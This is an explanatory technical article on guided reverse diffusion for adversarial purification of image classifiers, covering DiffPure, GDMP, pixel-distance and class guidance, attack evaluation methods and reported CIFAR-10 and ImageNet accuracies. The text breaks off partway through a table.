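# Guided reverse diffusion for adversarial purification: steering by the input image and by class

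## How diffusion purification works and why it can change the label

Diffusion purification is a defense for image classifiers. Before the classifier sees an image, the defender adds random noise to it, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns noise into realistic pictures. If someone has made small changes to the image to fool the classifier, the noise should drown them out, and the denoising should leave an ordinary picture. The defender doesn't need to retrain the classifier or know the attack in advance. However, denoising sometimes produces a realistic picture of something other than what the original showed. Guided reverse diffusion methods are meant to prevent this by also pushing each denoising step toward a target, either the input image or a class.

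### Attacks and accuracy

An adversarial example is an image x_adv = x + δ, where x is a clean image and δ is a small change, the perturbation, that an attacker chooses to make the classifier err. A budget γ limits the size of δ. Under an ℓ∞ budget, no color value may change by more than γ. Under an ℓ2 budget, the length of δ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) may not exceed γ. Many tests use CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so each color value can change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. People rarely notice a change of that size, but in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021) attacked an undefended classifier within this budget and reduced its accuracy from 95.80% to zero.

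A defense's standard accuracy is the share of clean images that the whole system, purifier plus classifier, labels correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that the system labels correctly. Robust accuracy depends on the attack used, so a weak attack makes a defense look better than it is.

The basic attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes how the classifier's loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back inside the budget wherever it has strayed outside, and repeats:

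x_{i+1} = Π( x_i + η · sign ∇L(f(x_i), y) )

Here f is the model under attack, y the true label, η the step size and Π the projection back into the budget. Purifiers complicate the attack because they add random noise and call a network many times. To handle the randomness, the attacker uses expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many runs of the defense, often 20. When gradients are hard to compute, the attacker can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces the difficult part with a simple function in the backward pass. Against a purifier, that function is usually the identity, so the attacker runs the purifier forward, takes the classifier's gradient at the purified image, and applies it to the input as though purification had changed nothing. Researchers widely use AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks, to compare defenses.

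An attack's strength depends as much on what the attacker knows as on the algorithm. In a preprocessor-blind attack, the attacker has full access to the classifier but none to the purifier, and so computes δ on the classifier alone. Yoon and colleagues call this the weakest attack on their list. An adaptive attack also uses knowledge of the purifier, and the strongest version follows the gradient through the entire defense. Results against adaptive attacks carry more weight, because a defense that works only while its design stays secret is much weaker than one that works when the attacker knows the design. *FlowPure* (2025), which introduces its own purifier, argues in favor of blind tests on the grounds that they better reflect the constraints on real attackers.

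### Noising, denoising and the score

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the version of the diffusion model on which many purifiers build. It has a forward process, which adds noise by a fixed recipe, and a reverse process, which a network learns. The recipe is a list of small variances β_1, …, β_T. With α_t = 1 − β_t, and ᾱ_t for the product of α_1 through α_t, one formula gives the noisy image at any level t:

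x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε, with ε drawn from N(0, I)

By step t, the forward process has scaled the image by √ᾱ_t and added Gaussian noise with standard deviation √(1 − ᾱ_t). Ho and colleagues used T = 1,000 steps, with β rising linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. On their pixel scale of −1 to 1, the image at step 100 has a weight of about 0.95 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. At step 200, these values are about 0.81 and 0.58. By step 1,000, almost nothing of the image remains.

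The reverse process goes back one step at a time, and each step is a draw from a Gaussian:

x_{t−1} drawn from N( μ_θ(x_t, t), Σ )

μ_θ(x_t, t) = (1/√α_t) · ( x_t − (β_t/√(1 − ᾱ_t)) · ε_θ(x_t, t) )

The network ε_θ estimates the noise in x_t. Training adds known noise to an image and penalizes the squared error of the network's estimate. The covariance Σ can be as simple as β_t times the identity matrix.

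There is a second way to read the same network, and guidance depends on it. The score is the gradient of the log-density of noisy images, ∇ log p(x_t). It points in the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, showed that the score is all one needs to learn in order to run the noising process backward. A noise estimate supplies it directly, since the score is approximately −ε_θ(x_t, t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t). Substituting this into the formula for the mean gives

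μ_θ(x_t, t) = (1/√α_t) · ( x_t + β_t · score )

so every denoising step is a short move uphill in probability, plus a little fresh noise. The training images are clean. Pictures that carry an attacker's δ are therefore not among those the model has learned to treat as probable, and this is the reason to expect denoising to remove δ.

### DiffPure, the unguided baseline

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) turns the forward and reverse processes into a defense called DiffPure. DiffPure first puts the possibly attacked image in place of x_0 in the forward formula and jumps straight to a chosen noise level t*. It then runs the reverse process from t* down to zero and gives the result to an ordinary classifier. The main setting is t*, measured as a fraction of the full process. The paper usually uses 0.1 for CIFAR-10, or about 100 of 1,000 steps. The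 reverse process doesn't refer back to the input image, so anything the purified image has in common with the input must have survived in the noisy image at t*.

At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues measured a standard accuracy of 89.02% and a robust accuracy of 70.64% under AutoAttack. The robust accuracy was about five points higher than that of the best comparable classifiers trained on adversarial examples. The gradients were hard to compute because backpropagating through a long chain of denoising steps takes an impractical amount of memory. Nie and colleagues therefore used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation. This method is exact in theory, but in practice the numerical solver introduces errors.

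Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a surrogate instead. They removed the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, which made the chain short enough to follow directly. Their results for DiffPure, all at the same budget on CIFAR-10, show how far robust accuracy depends on the attack:

| Attack on DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.45% |
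| PGD with EOT, adjoint gradients | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack | 63.60% |
| PGD with EOT, surrogate gradients | 46.84% |

The last row is the fairest baseline for any guided method at this budget. Beating 81% under BPDA is weak evidence for a guided purifier.

### Too little noise, too much noise

Why should adding noise help at all? Nie and colleagues proved that as t grows, the distribution of noisy clean images and the distribution of noisy attacked images move steadily closer, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard gauge of how far apart two distributions are). For a single image this takes one line. At level t the clean and the attacked version are two Gaussian clouds of equal spread, with centers √ᾱ_t · δ apart, so their divergence is

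ᾱ_t ‖δ‖² / ( 2(1 − ᾱ_t) )

which shrinks toward zero as noise accumulates. But nothing in the formula is special to δ. Put a clean picture of something else, x′, in place of the attacked image, and the divergence becomes ᾱ_t ‖x − x′‖² / (2(1 − ᾱ_t)). Noise wears down the difference between a cat and a dog by exactly the same factor as it wears down the attack. The defense has room to work only because δ is short and the distance between two photographs is usually long.

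At the levels DiffPure uses, the noise blurs the adversarial perturbation but does not erase it, so the denoiser has to remove what remains. Yoon and colleagues, who also add noise before purifying, describe the noise as screening out the much smaller perturbation. That is right for individual pixels, where the noise at step 100 is about five times as large as a perturbation of 8/255. But an attack is a coordinated pattern over all 3,072 color values of a CIFAR-10 image. If the attacker uses the full budget on every value, the whole pattern is about ten times as large as the noise along the pattern's direction at step 100, and about five times as large at step 200.

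Adding more noise would remove what is left of the adversarial perturbation, but it also makes the purified image more likely to change class. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD* that the convergence theorem does not guarantee that a purified image belongs to the class it started from. They illustrate this with data clustered around 1 and −1, where a sample that begins at 1 can come back at −1. The probability is easy to calculate in the simplest case, where the data take only these two values, equally often. If a sample starts at 1 and its noisy value lands at its average, a perfect denoiser, which draws from the correct distribution of possible originals, returns −1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(2ᾱ_t/(1 − ᾱ_t))). This probability grows with the amount of noise, from negligible at ᾱ_t = 0.9 to 12% at ᾱ_t = 0.5 and 44% at ᾱ_t = 0.1. A better model would not help, because the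 noise has removed information about the starting point and the denoiser can only replace it with something plausible.

Nie and colleagues also bound the distance between the purified image and the clean one. Their bound is the length of δ plus two terms that grow with t*. With no noise, it equals the length of δ because the attacked image passes through unchanged. An upper bound does not show that images drift that far or that drift changes their class, but the measurements are consistent with drift that grows with t* and changes some labels. As Nie and colleagues increased t*, standard accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose and then fell, peaking at a t* between 0.075 and 0.15 depending on the attack. Lee and Kim found the same pattern under PGD with EOT, but their robust accuracy peaked at a higher noise level, near step 200. A stronger attack ought to require more noise, but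 the two experiments differ in several ways, so I would not conclude much from the difference.

Against an attacker who ignores the purifier, extra noise can lower both standard and robust accuracy. In Yoon and colleagues' experiments, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 already countered most of the perturbation. Raising the standard deviation to 0.25 lowered standard accuracy from 93.09% to 86.14% and robust accuracy under the preprocessor-blind attack from 85.45% to 80.24%.

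A label flip, where the classifier gives a purified image a class other than the true one, can therefore have two causes. The first is that the purified image still looks like the original, but enough of the perturbation δ remains to fool the classifier. The second is that the noise has removed what identified the object, and the denoiser has produced a convincing picture of something else. In the second case, the classifier correctly identifies what the purified image shows, and a person looking at it would choose the same class.

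Clean images contain no δ, so they help to separate the effect of lost content from that of surviving perturbations. Lee and Kim list DiffPure at 90.07% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, against 95.80% for the undefended classifier of the same architecture in Yoon and colleagues' tests. Lost content thus lowers accuracy by roughly six percentage points, and the strongest attack lowers it by another forty-three. Surviving perturbations do not explain all of the second drop, since an attacker who can follow gradients through the purifier can also choose δ so that the denoising itself changes the image's class. Still, the comparison suggests that lost content is the smaller part of the problem at this noise level. It matters more indirectly, because t* is kept low to preserve content, and a low t* lets perturbations survive.

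Some purifiers address this by changing the noise. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes a method that replaces the shared t* with a noise level for each input, estimated from the size of the input's score. *MANI-Pure* (2025) adapts the noise to the image's frequency bands, on the grounds that uniform noise can damage the structure of clean images. Guidance changes the denoising instead of the noise.

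### Guidance from Bayes' rule

Let c stand for something the defender knows, or believes, about the clean image. The aim is to denoise toward images that are probable given c, rather than toward images that are merely probable. Bayes' rule relates the two:

p(x_t | c) = p(x_t) · p(c | x_t) / p(c)

Taking logarithms gives

log p(x_t | c) = log p(x_t) + log p(c | x_t) + constant

The constant is −log p(c), which does not depend on x_t and vanishes from the gradient:

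∇ log p(x_t | c) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(c | x_t)

The first term on the right is the score that the diffusion model already supplies, and the second is the guidance. Song and colleagues stress that one unconditional model can therefore work with many conditions without retraining. The defender only has to add a way to compute how well a noisy image fits c.

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, worked out what the extra term does to a single denoising step. Without c, the log-density of the next image is a quadratic centered on the mean μ:

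log p(x_{t−1} | x_t) = −½ (x_{t−1} − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x_{t−1} − μ) + constant

If the steps are small, log p(c | x_{t−1}) is close to a straight line over the narrow region where x_{t−1} can fall. Write g for its gradient at μ. Then

log p(c | x_{t−1}) ≈ (x_{t−1} − μ)ᵀ g + constant

Adding the two lines and completing the square gives another quadratic with the same Σ, now centered on μ + Σg. So the guided step is the old step with its mean shifted:

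x_{t−1} drawn from N( μ + s·Σ·g, Σ )

The factor s is the guidance scale, which equals 1 in the derivation. Using a larger s is equivalent to raising p(c | x_t) to the power s and renormalizing, which concentrates the result on images that fit c best. Σ shrinks as the noise decreases, so the same gradient moves the image less in the last steps than in the early ones.

Dhariwal and Nichol used the formula to generate pictures of a requested class, with a classifier trained on noisy images supplying g. At s = 1 the classifier gave the requested class a probability of around 50%, but the pictures did not look like that class. At s = 10 they did, but they were less varied. The result at s = 1 is a warning for purification, because a gradient can raise a classifier's confidence without putting the object in the picture. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) says that one can interpret sampling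 with classifier guidance as a gradient-based adversarial attack on the classifier.

For purification, c can be the input image or a class. If c is the input image, p(c | x_t) is high when the image being denoised resembles the input, and g moves it toward the input. GDMP measures this resemblance by pixel distance. If c is a class, g raises the probability of that class, as in COUP, which uses the classifier's confidence. Nguyen and colleagues state two corresponding conditions. The proximity condition requires the purified image to lie within a set distance of the original, and the class condition requires it to keep the original's class. Meeting the proximity condition helps meet the class condition as long as the classifier's output changes little over short distances. However, Bayes' rule applies equally to a wrong c, and a defender under attack has neither the clean image nor its true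 label. The defender has only x_adv, which contains δ, and must get any label from a classifier run on x_adv or on something made from it.

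## Pulling the result toward the input image by pixel distance

A defender who doesn't have the clean image x can use the attacked image x_adv as the guide instead. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea in its purifier, GDMP. The attacker's budget keeps x_adv close to x in pixel values, so a purified image that stays close to x_adv also stays close to x. But if it stays too close to x_adv, it keeps the perturbation too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and much of their design concerns how strongly to pull the image toward x_adv and when.

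Apart from the pull toward the input image, GDMP works much like DiffPure, using a diffusion model and a classifier that others had already trained on clean images.

### The guided step

To steer toward x_adv with Bayes' rule, GDMP needs p(x_adv | x_t). Wang and colleagues interpret this as the probability that x_t will end up, after the remaining denoising, as a clean image close to x_adv. They have no exact formula for it, so they use a heuristic that gives a higher value when the distance is smaller:

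p(x_adv | x_t) = (1/Z) · exp( −s · D(x_t, x_adv^t) )

Here D is a distance between two images, s is the guidance scale and Z is a normalizing factor. The guide, x_adv^t, is the input x_adv noised to the same level as x_t using the forward formula.

Adding noise to the guide helps because a noisy image differs from a noise-free one at almost every pixel, even if both show the same thing. Pulling x_t toward a noise-free guide would therefore also remove some of x_t's noise ahead of schedule. The diffusion model expects a known amount of noise at each step, so its estimates would become less accurate.

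Taking the logarithm of the heuristic and then the gradient gives

∇ log p(x_adv | x_t) = −s · ∇D(x_t, x_adv^t)

This treats Z as a constant. For squared error it is one, because moving x_t only moves the whole distribution along with it. For the other distance in GDMP, SSIM, Z can change with x_t, so the formula is a further approximation. Putting the gradient into the guided step from Bayes' rule shifts the mean:

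x_{t−1} drawn from N( μ_θ(x_t, t) − s·Σ·∇D(x_t, x_adv^t), Σ )

The extra term takes little compute because its gradient doesn't pass through the diffusion model. Song and Lai (2023), in *MimicDiffusion*, instead compare x_adv with the network's current estimate of the finished image, which takes more compute because the gradient must pass through the network. They also point out that the guidance gradient contains the attacker's perturbation.

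### Squared error and structural similarity

Wang and colleagues tried two distances. The mean squared error is the average squared difference between corresponding color values:

D(x, y) = (1/n) · Σ_i (x_i − y_i)²

For a CIFAR-10 image, n = 3,072. The gradient with respect to x is (2/n)(x − y), so at each step the guidance moves every color value a small fraction of the way toward the corresponding value in the guide, regardless of neighboring pixels.

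The other distance is the negative of the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small windows of the two images. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average brightness of a window in each image, σ₁ and σ₂ the standard deviations, and σ₁₂ the covariance between the two. Then, for that window,

SSIM = [ (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁) ] · [ (2σ₁₂ + C₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂) ]

The left factor compares the two windows' brightness. The right factor compares their contrast and structure, meaning whether they get lighter and darker in the same places. The overall score is the average over all windows, and it reaches its maximum of 1 only when the images are identical. The small constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by numbers near zero. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) explains that the recommended version uses windows of 11 by 11 pixels, weighted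 toward the center, with C₁ = (0.01 · 255)² and C₂ = (0.03 · 255)² for pixel values from 0 to 255. On a 32-by-32 photograph, this window covers about a third of the image's width.

The two distances can disagree considerably. Brightening a picture slightly and evenly barely lowers its SSIM, while a blur with the same mean squared error lowers it a lot. SSIM also responds to relative changes in contrast, so a faint pattern counts for more in a clear sky than in foliage. Both distances measure how similar two images look without using any information about what the images show.

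### How hard to pull

The scale s controls the compromise between preserving content and removing the attack. Wang and colleagues let it vary with the step. In the guide x_adv^t, each value of the perturbation lies between −√ᾱ_t·γ and +√ᾱ_t·γ, because γ is the most the attacker may change. Nearly all values of the Gaussian noise lie within three standard deviations, between −3√(1 − ᾱ_t) and +3√(1 − ᾱ_t). They set the scale in proportion to the ratio of these two bounds:

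s_t = a · 3√(1 − ᾱ_t) / ( γ√ᾱ_t )

The constant a is chosen by experiment. The reasoning is that the defender can pull hard at high noise levels without copying the perturbation, because the noise in the guide hides it. The pull should be gentle near the end, when the guide is almost x_adv itself.

The table shows this calculation for a = 1 and Ho and colleagues' linear noise schedule. A budget of 8/255 of the pixel range is γ = 16/255, or about 0.063, because pixel values run from −1 to 1.

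| Step t | Standard deviation of the noise | Largest perturbation in the guide | s_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.063 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.063 | 2.1 |
| 36 | 0.127 | 0.062 | 6.1 |
| 50 | 0.170 | 0.062 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 0.321 | 0.059 | 16 |
| 400 | 0.897 | 0.028 | 97 |

In a run that starts at step 36, the scale falls from about 6.1 to 0.48, a thirteenfold drop. The pull falls faster than the scale because the formula also multiplies by Σ. If Σ is β_t, it drops from about 0.0008 to 0.0001 over the same run, so s_t·Σ falls by a factor of about 100. Most of the steering therefore happens in the early steps.

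Setting a = 1 shows the shape of the rule, but with mean squared error the pull would have almost no effect. The gradient is divided by 3,072, so even at step 36 the pull would close only about three millionths of the gap between x_t and the guide. If D were the sum of squared differences instead, the same step would close about 1% of the gap, and the pulls over a 36-step run would add up to about 13%. The constant a therefore largely determines the strength of the guidance, and Wang and colleagues say that it depends on the image resolution and the choice of distance.

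The rule also requires the defender to know the attack budget γ, which a real attacker won't disclose. If the true budget is twice what the defender assumed, the pull is twice as strong as the rule recommends. As γ approaches zero, the scale grows without limit. This suits an unattacked image, which is best copied unchanged, but the defender doesn't know which images are unattacked. The defender could absorb the factor 3/γ into a and keep only the shape √(1 − ᾱ_t)/√ᾱ_t, which doesn't depend on the attack, but would still have to choose a. Choosing it by accuracy against a particular attack builds knowledge of that attack into the defense.

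A more serious problem is that the rule compares noise and perturbation one color value at a time. At step 36, the noise is about twice as large as the perturbation in a single value, but along the direction of a full-budget attack pattern, the perturbation is about 27 times as large as the noise. The argument for pulling hard at step 36 is therefore weaker than the formula suggests.

### Several short runs

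GDMP purifies the same image several times. Wang and colleagues found that several short runs did better than one long one, because a later run can remove what an earlier run missed. The full procedure is as follows:

1. Add noise to the current image up to level t*.
2. At each step from t* down to 1, add noise to the input to match the current level, compute the gradient of the distance, and draw x_{t−1} from the shifted Gaussian.
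3. Use the result as the new current image and go back to the beginning, until M runs are complete.
4. Give the final image to the classifier.

Every run uses the same guide. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) describes the distance as always measured between the image in progress and the initial input. Each run adds a little drift, and without guidance, accuracy in Wang and colleagues' experiments eventually fell as the number of runs increased. A fixed guide counteracts the drift, but it also brings the original attacked image back into every run.

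Lee and Kim later varied the number of runs under a much stronger attack, PGD with EOT, with a noise level of 100 steps. More runs raised robust accuracy but steadily lowered standard accuracy. Some of the robustness gain may come from the difficulty of following gradients through many runs. When the defense used five runs, the attack worked best if it simulated only three, which suggests that it wasn't making full use of the longer chain.

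### Accuracy in GDMP's own tests

On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues began with a preprocessor-blind PGD attack at 8/255, which ignores the purifier. It reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy from 95.10% to zero. With four purification runs of 36 steps each, robust accuracy was 88.74% without guidance, 90.06% with squared-error guidance and 90.10% with SSIM guidance. So even against this attack, noise and denoising accounted for nearly all the recovered accuracy, and guidance added about 1.3 percentage points. On the 10,000 test images, that gain is about three times the standard error of the difference, so it is probably real. The results for the two distances differ by four images.

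Standard accuracy was 93.5% in all three versions. If guidance restored content that the noise had destroyed, we would expect it to help with clean images too. But there may have been little to restore, since the unguided purifier was already within two points of the undefended classifier. The main result is therefore weak evidence either way on whether guidance prevents label flips. Lee and Kim did find a gain on clean images in later tests.

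The evidence for that comes from Wang and colleagues' tests with more noising steps. As the number of steps grew, the unguided purifier lost accuracy while the guided one largely kept it, as one would expect if the guide restores content that has disappeared from x_t. The guidance was originally meant to allow more noise and thus stronger purification. Yet their main CIFAR-10 tests used only 36 and 50 steps, well below DiffPure's usual 100, so even with guidance, long noising was apparently not good enough to replace short noising.

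The adaptive tests used BPDA with EOT, again at 8/255, and the attacker knew how long the purification was. Robust accuracy was 79.83% with 40 attack iterations and 79.57% with 100. Yoon and colleagues' purifier had scored 70.01% and 69.71% under the corresponding attacks. Wang and colleagues also tried SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients by querying the system on random nearby images. Robust accuracy under SPSA was 87.44% with 1,280 queries.

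These figures are hard to compare with those for the blind attacks because GDMP used two runs of 50 steps against the adaptive attacks instead of four runs of 36. The adaptive comparison has no unguided version, so the 79.57% can't show whether guidance helped. BPDA's gradients skip the purifier, so the attacker knows the purifier's settings but doesn't exploit how guidance responds to the input. When Lee and Kim computed gradients through an approximation of the whole purifier, the robust accuracy of the squared-error version of GDMP was only 24.06%.

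Wang and colleagues also tested GDMP on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. To save time, they shortened the schedule from 1,000 steps to 250 and used a noising length of 45.

| Classifier | Attack | Budget | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Blind PGD, 100 iterations | 4/255 | 70.17% | 68.78% |
| ResNet-152 | Blind PGD, 40 iterations | 4/255 | 73.71% | 70.94% |
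| ResNet-152 | Blind PGD toward a random class, 40 iterations | 16/255 | 73.71% | 73.45% |
| ResNet-152 | BPDA | 16/255 | 73.71% | 68.8% |

The attack behind the 73.45% is weak despite its large budget. It succeeds only if the classifier picks one particular wrong class out of 999, and its designer doesn't know that a purifier will alter the image. The same classifier did worse at a quarter of the budget when any wrong class counted as a success. The BPDA figure is more informative, although it comes from a random sample of 5,000 images and has the same weakness as on CIFAR-10.

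How much guidance contributed on ImageNet is unclear. In a separate test of shortened schedules, Wang and colleagues ran the purifier without guidance against PGD and measured 67.77% accuracy with 250 steps. That is one to three points below the guided results at 4/255, but they don't state which classifier they used, and accuracy differs between the two classifiers by about as much. Shortening the schedule lowered accuracy only slightly in the same test. Accuracy was 66.05% with 25 steps and never exceeded 67.80% at any schedule length up to 500.

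### Starting from pure noise

If the guide can restore content after long noising, one can go further and leave the noised input out altogether. Wu, Ye and Gu (2022), in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification from Random Noise*, begin the denoising from random noise that contains no trace of the input. The input serves only as the guide. (Song and Lai describe GDMP itself as working this way, but its algorithm starts from the noised input.)

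Starting from pure noise prevents the perturbation from entering through the starting point, which is the reason Song and Lai give for using the same kind of start in MimicDiffusion. However, everything the purified image has in common with the input must then come through the guidance. In GDMP, a weak pull still leaves a recognizable picture because much of the original survives 36 steps of noise, but with a pure-noise start it produces a realistic picture of something unrelated. The defender therefore has to pull fairly hard toward an image that contains the perturbation.

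On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 89.62% under PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, about the same as GDMP's 90% under its blind attack. They also relate diffusion models to randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image by vote and can prove that no perturbation below a certain length changes the answer. Their models beat standard randomized smoothing by 5% when the guaranteed ℓ2 radius is above 0.5, but this part of their work uses unguided models and has no bearing on guidance.

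### Guidance without fresh noise

In GDMP's formula, the strength of the pull depends on the randomness of the sampler. The guided step shifts the mean by −s·Σ·∇D, where Σ is the variance of the fresh noise that the sampler adds at each step. Some samplers add no noise after the start, so Σ is zero and the shift disappears. A purifier that starts from the noised input would then behave like an unguided one, but a purifier that starts from pure noise would lose its only connection to the input and produce a random picture. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, the classifier's label for that picture would be right about 10% of the time, with or without an attack.

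Such a failure would come from the guidance formula, so it wouldn't show that a purifier needs randomness to resist attacks. The evidence on whether it does is mixed. Nie and colleagues concluded from their experiments on DiffPure that adding noise in both the forward and the reverse process is important for robustness. Lee and Kim compared the usual random sampler with DDIM, which in its standard form adds no fresh noise, under PGD with EOT at the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Both samplers started from the noised input. At a noise level of 100 steps, robust accuracy was 44.77% with the random sampler and 37.15% with DDIM. At 200 steps, it was 50.43% and 51.29%. Removing the sampler's randomness therefore lowered accuracy only at the lower noise level, and accuracy stayed well above chance at both levels.

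In MimicDiffusion, Song and Lai add the guidance gradient directly to x_{t−1} with its own weight instead of scaling it by the variance, so it still pulls the sample toward the input image when the sampler adds no fresh noise.

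## Whether staying close to the input lets the perturbation back in

The argument for pulling a purified image toward x_adv has three premises:

1. The attacked image is close to the clean image.
2. Any image close to the attacked image is therefore close to the clean image.
3. Any image close to the clean image belongs to the same class.

Keeping the purified image near the input isn't enough to protect the label, because the closest image to x_adv is x_adv itself, which the classifier gets wrong. There must therefore be an error in the combined argument that a defender can protect the label this way.

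### Closeness and class

The attack budget guarantees that x_adv is close to x. On a CIFAR-10 image with color values from 0 to 1, a perturbation that changes each value by at most 8/255 has a length of at most about 1.74. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured a length of about 1.08 for PGD attacks.

The step from x_adv to x is also sound. For any purified image x̂, the triangle inequality gives

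‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖x̂ − x_adv‖ + ‖δ‖

However, the right-hand side is still ‖δ‖ when x̂ reaches x_adv. So moving x̂ closer to x_adv can at best guarantee that x̂ is within ‖δ‖ of the clean image, which was already true of x_adv.

The premise about class holds for what people see in the image but fails for the classifier's output. Using an attack within this budget, Wang and colleagues reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy to zero, so every clean image that it had classified correctly had a misclassified image close by. Nguyen and colleagues add that attacked images lie near the boundaries between classes, and that a significant part of the region around these images belongs to the wrong class.

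A purified image can also get the right label when it is further from the clean image than the attacked one was. Yuezhang and Wei found that unguided purification moves attacked images away from the clean ones. With the usual random sampler, the distance on CIFAR-10 grew from 1.08 to 3.64, the largest change to any color value grew from 0.031 to 0.316, and SSIM fell from 0.965 to 0.796. The same kind of purifier, with 100 noising steps, still classified 71.9% of images correctly under PGD.

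Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a purified image should also keep a minimum distance from the input, which confines it to a ring around the input. Their purifier, NADD, combines this with much more noise and reached 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, 2.07 points above the previous best. It is hard to tell from that figure how much the ring contributed. A minimum distance can't remove δ by itself, because the direction of the move matters too. In a space of 3,072 color values, a step in a random direction typically moves the image along the attack pattern by only about 1/55 of the step's length. An image could therefore be well beyond the minimum distance and still contain nearly all of δ.

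### The perturbation in the guidance gradient

Song and Lai show where δ enters. Guidance moves the image against the gradient of its squared distance from x_adv, and that direction splits into two parts:

−∇‖x̂ − x_adv‖² = −2(x̂ − x − δ) = −2(x̂ − x) + 2δ

The term −2(x̂ − x) is the guidance the defender would get if the guide image were clean. The term 2δ pushes the image in the direction of the attacker's perturbation. In Song and Lai's setting, x̂ is the network's estimate of the finished image, so the chain rule multiplies both terms by the same matrix of derivatives.

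GDMP noises its guide, which reduces the perturbation in it to √ᾱ_t · δ. With summed squared error and the scale rule of Wang and colleagues, the perturbation's contribution to the guidance is

2√ᾱ_t · δ · 3a√(1 − ᾱ_t) / (γ√ᾱ_t) = 6a√(1 − ᾱ_t) · δ/γ

before multiplication by Σ. (Mean squared error divides it by a further 3,072.) Each entry of δ/γ lies between −1 and 1, so a full-budget attack produces a push of the same size whatever the budget, as long as the defender has assumed the right γ. Over a run of 36 steps, the factor in front of δ/γ falls from about 0.76a to 0.06a, and Σ shrinks along with it. The push becomes very weak in the last steps, but it never reaches zero.

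The scale s_t multiplies both the pull toward the clean image and the push along δ, so lowering it weakens both by the same factor and doesn't separate the attack from the content.

The noise in the guide also hides δ less well over a whole run than in a single step. If the purifier draws new noise for the guide at each step, the noise partly cancels across steps, while δ always pushes in the same direction. Over 36 equally weighted steps, the total push along δ would grow 36-fold, but the noise only about sixfold. How much of this ends up in the purified image depends on how much the denoiser removes along the way.

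### A Gaussian example

A simple calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows what kind of perturbation gets through. Take one direction in image space and suppose that clean images vary along it as a Gaussian with mean m and variance v. Let y be the attacked image's position in that direction. A guided purifier looks for an x̂ that is both probable and close to y, so it maximizes

−(x̂ − m)²/(2v) − s(x̂ − y)²

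Setting the derivative to zero gives

x̂ − m = w(y − m), where w = 2sv/(1 + 2sv)

Since y is the clean position x plus δ, this is the same as

x̂ − m = w(x − m) + wδ

The purifier keeps a share w of the true detail and the same share of the perturbation. Sampling from the guided distribution, instead of picking its peak, gives the same result on average. The table shows w for several variances and guidance scales.

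| Natural variance v | s = 0.5 | s = 5 | s = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

At s = 5, the purifier removes 91% of a perturbation in a direction where clean images hardly vary, but only 9% where they vary a lot. Perturbations that look like natural variation therefore mostly survive. A preprocessor-blind attacker has no reason to favor these directions, but an adaptive attacker finds them automatically, because the gradient through the purifier is multiplied in each direction by w, the fraction of the perturbation that survives.

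The example also raises the question of whether pixel guidance does anything that adding less noise wouldn't. Suppose the purifier noises the input to level t and then denoises it perfectly, without guidance. On average it keeps a share

ᾱ_t v / (ᾱ_t v + 1 − ᾱ_t)

of any deviation. This equals w when 2s = ᾱ_t/(1 − ᾱ_t), so guidance from pure noise at s = 5 keeps as much as plain noising to about step 93. If the purifier starts from the noised input and also uses guidance, the two effects add up, as though the defender had chosen a lower noise level. We would then expect guidance at a fixed noise level to raise standard accuracy and lower robust accuracy.

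Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, found this pattern at 100 noising steps under PGD with EOT. GDMP had higher standard accuracy than DiffPure (95.51% against 91.21%) but lower robust accuracy (47.07% against 54.10%). Real images aren't Gaussian, so the example can't show that guidance is always equivalent to less noise. But it does mean a guided purifier needs to beat an unguided one run at the unguided one's best noise level, not just at the same noise level.

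### How much of the perturbation purification leaves

Yuezhang and Wei directly measured the share of an input change that remains after unguided purification. A purifier's output depends heavily on its random draws, so they fixed the draws, made small random changes to the input, and compared the length of each change before and after purification. They also attacked the purifier with PGD, using the same draws for the attack and the test.

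| Noising steps | Share of a small random change left | Robust accuracy with fixed draws |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.1% |
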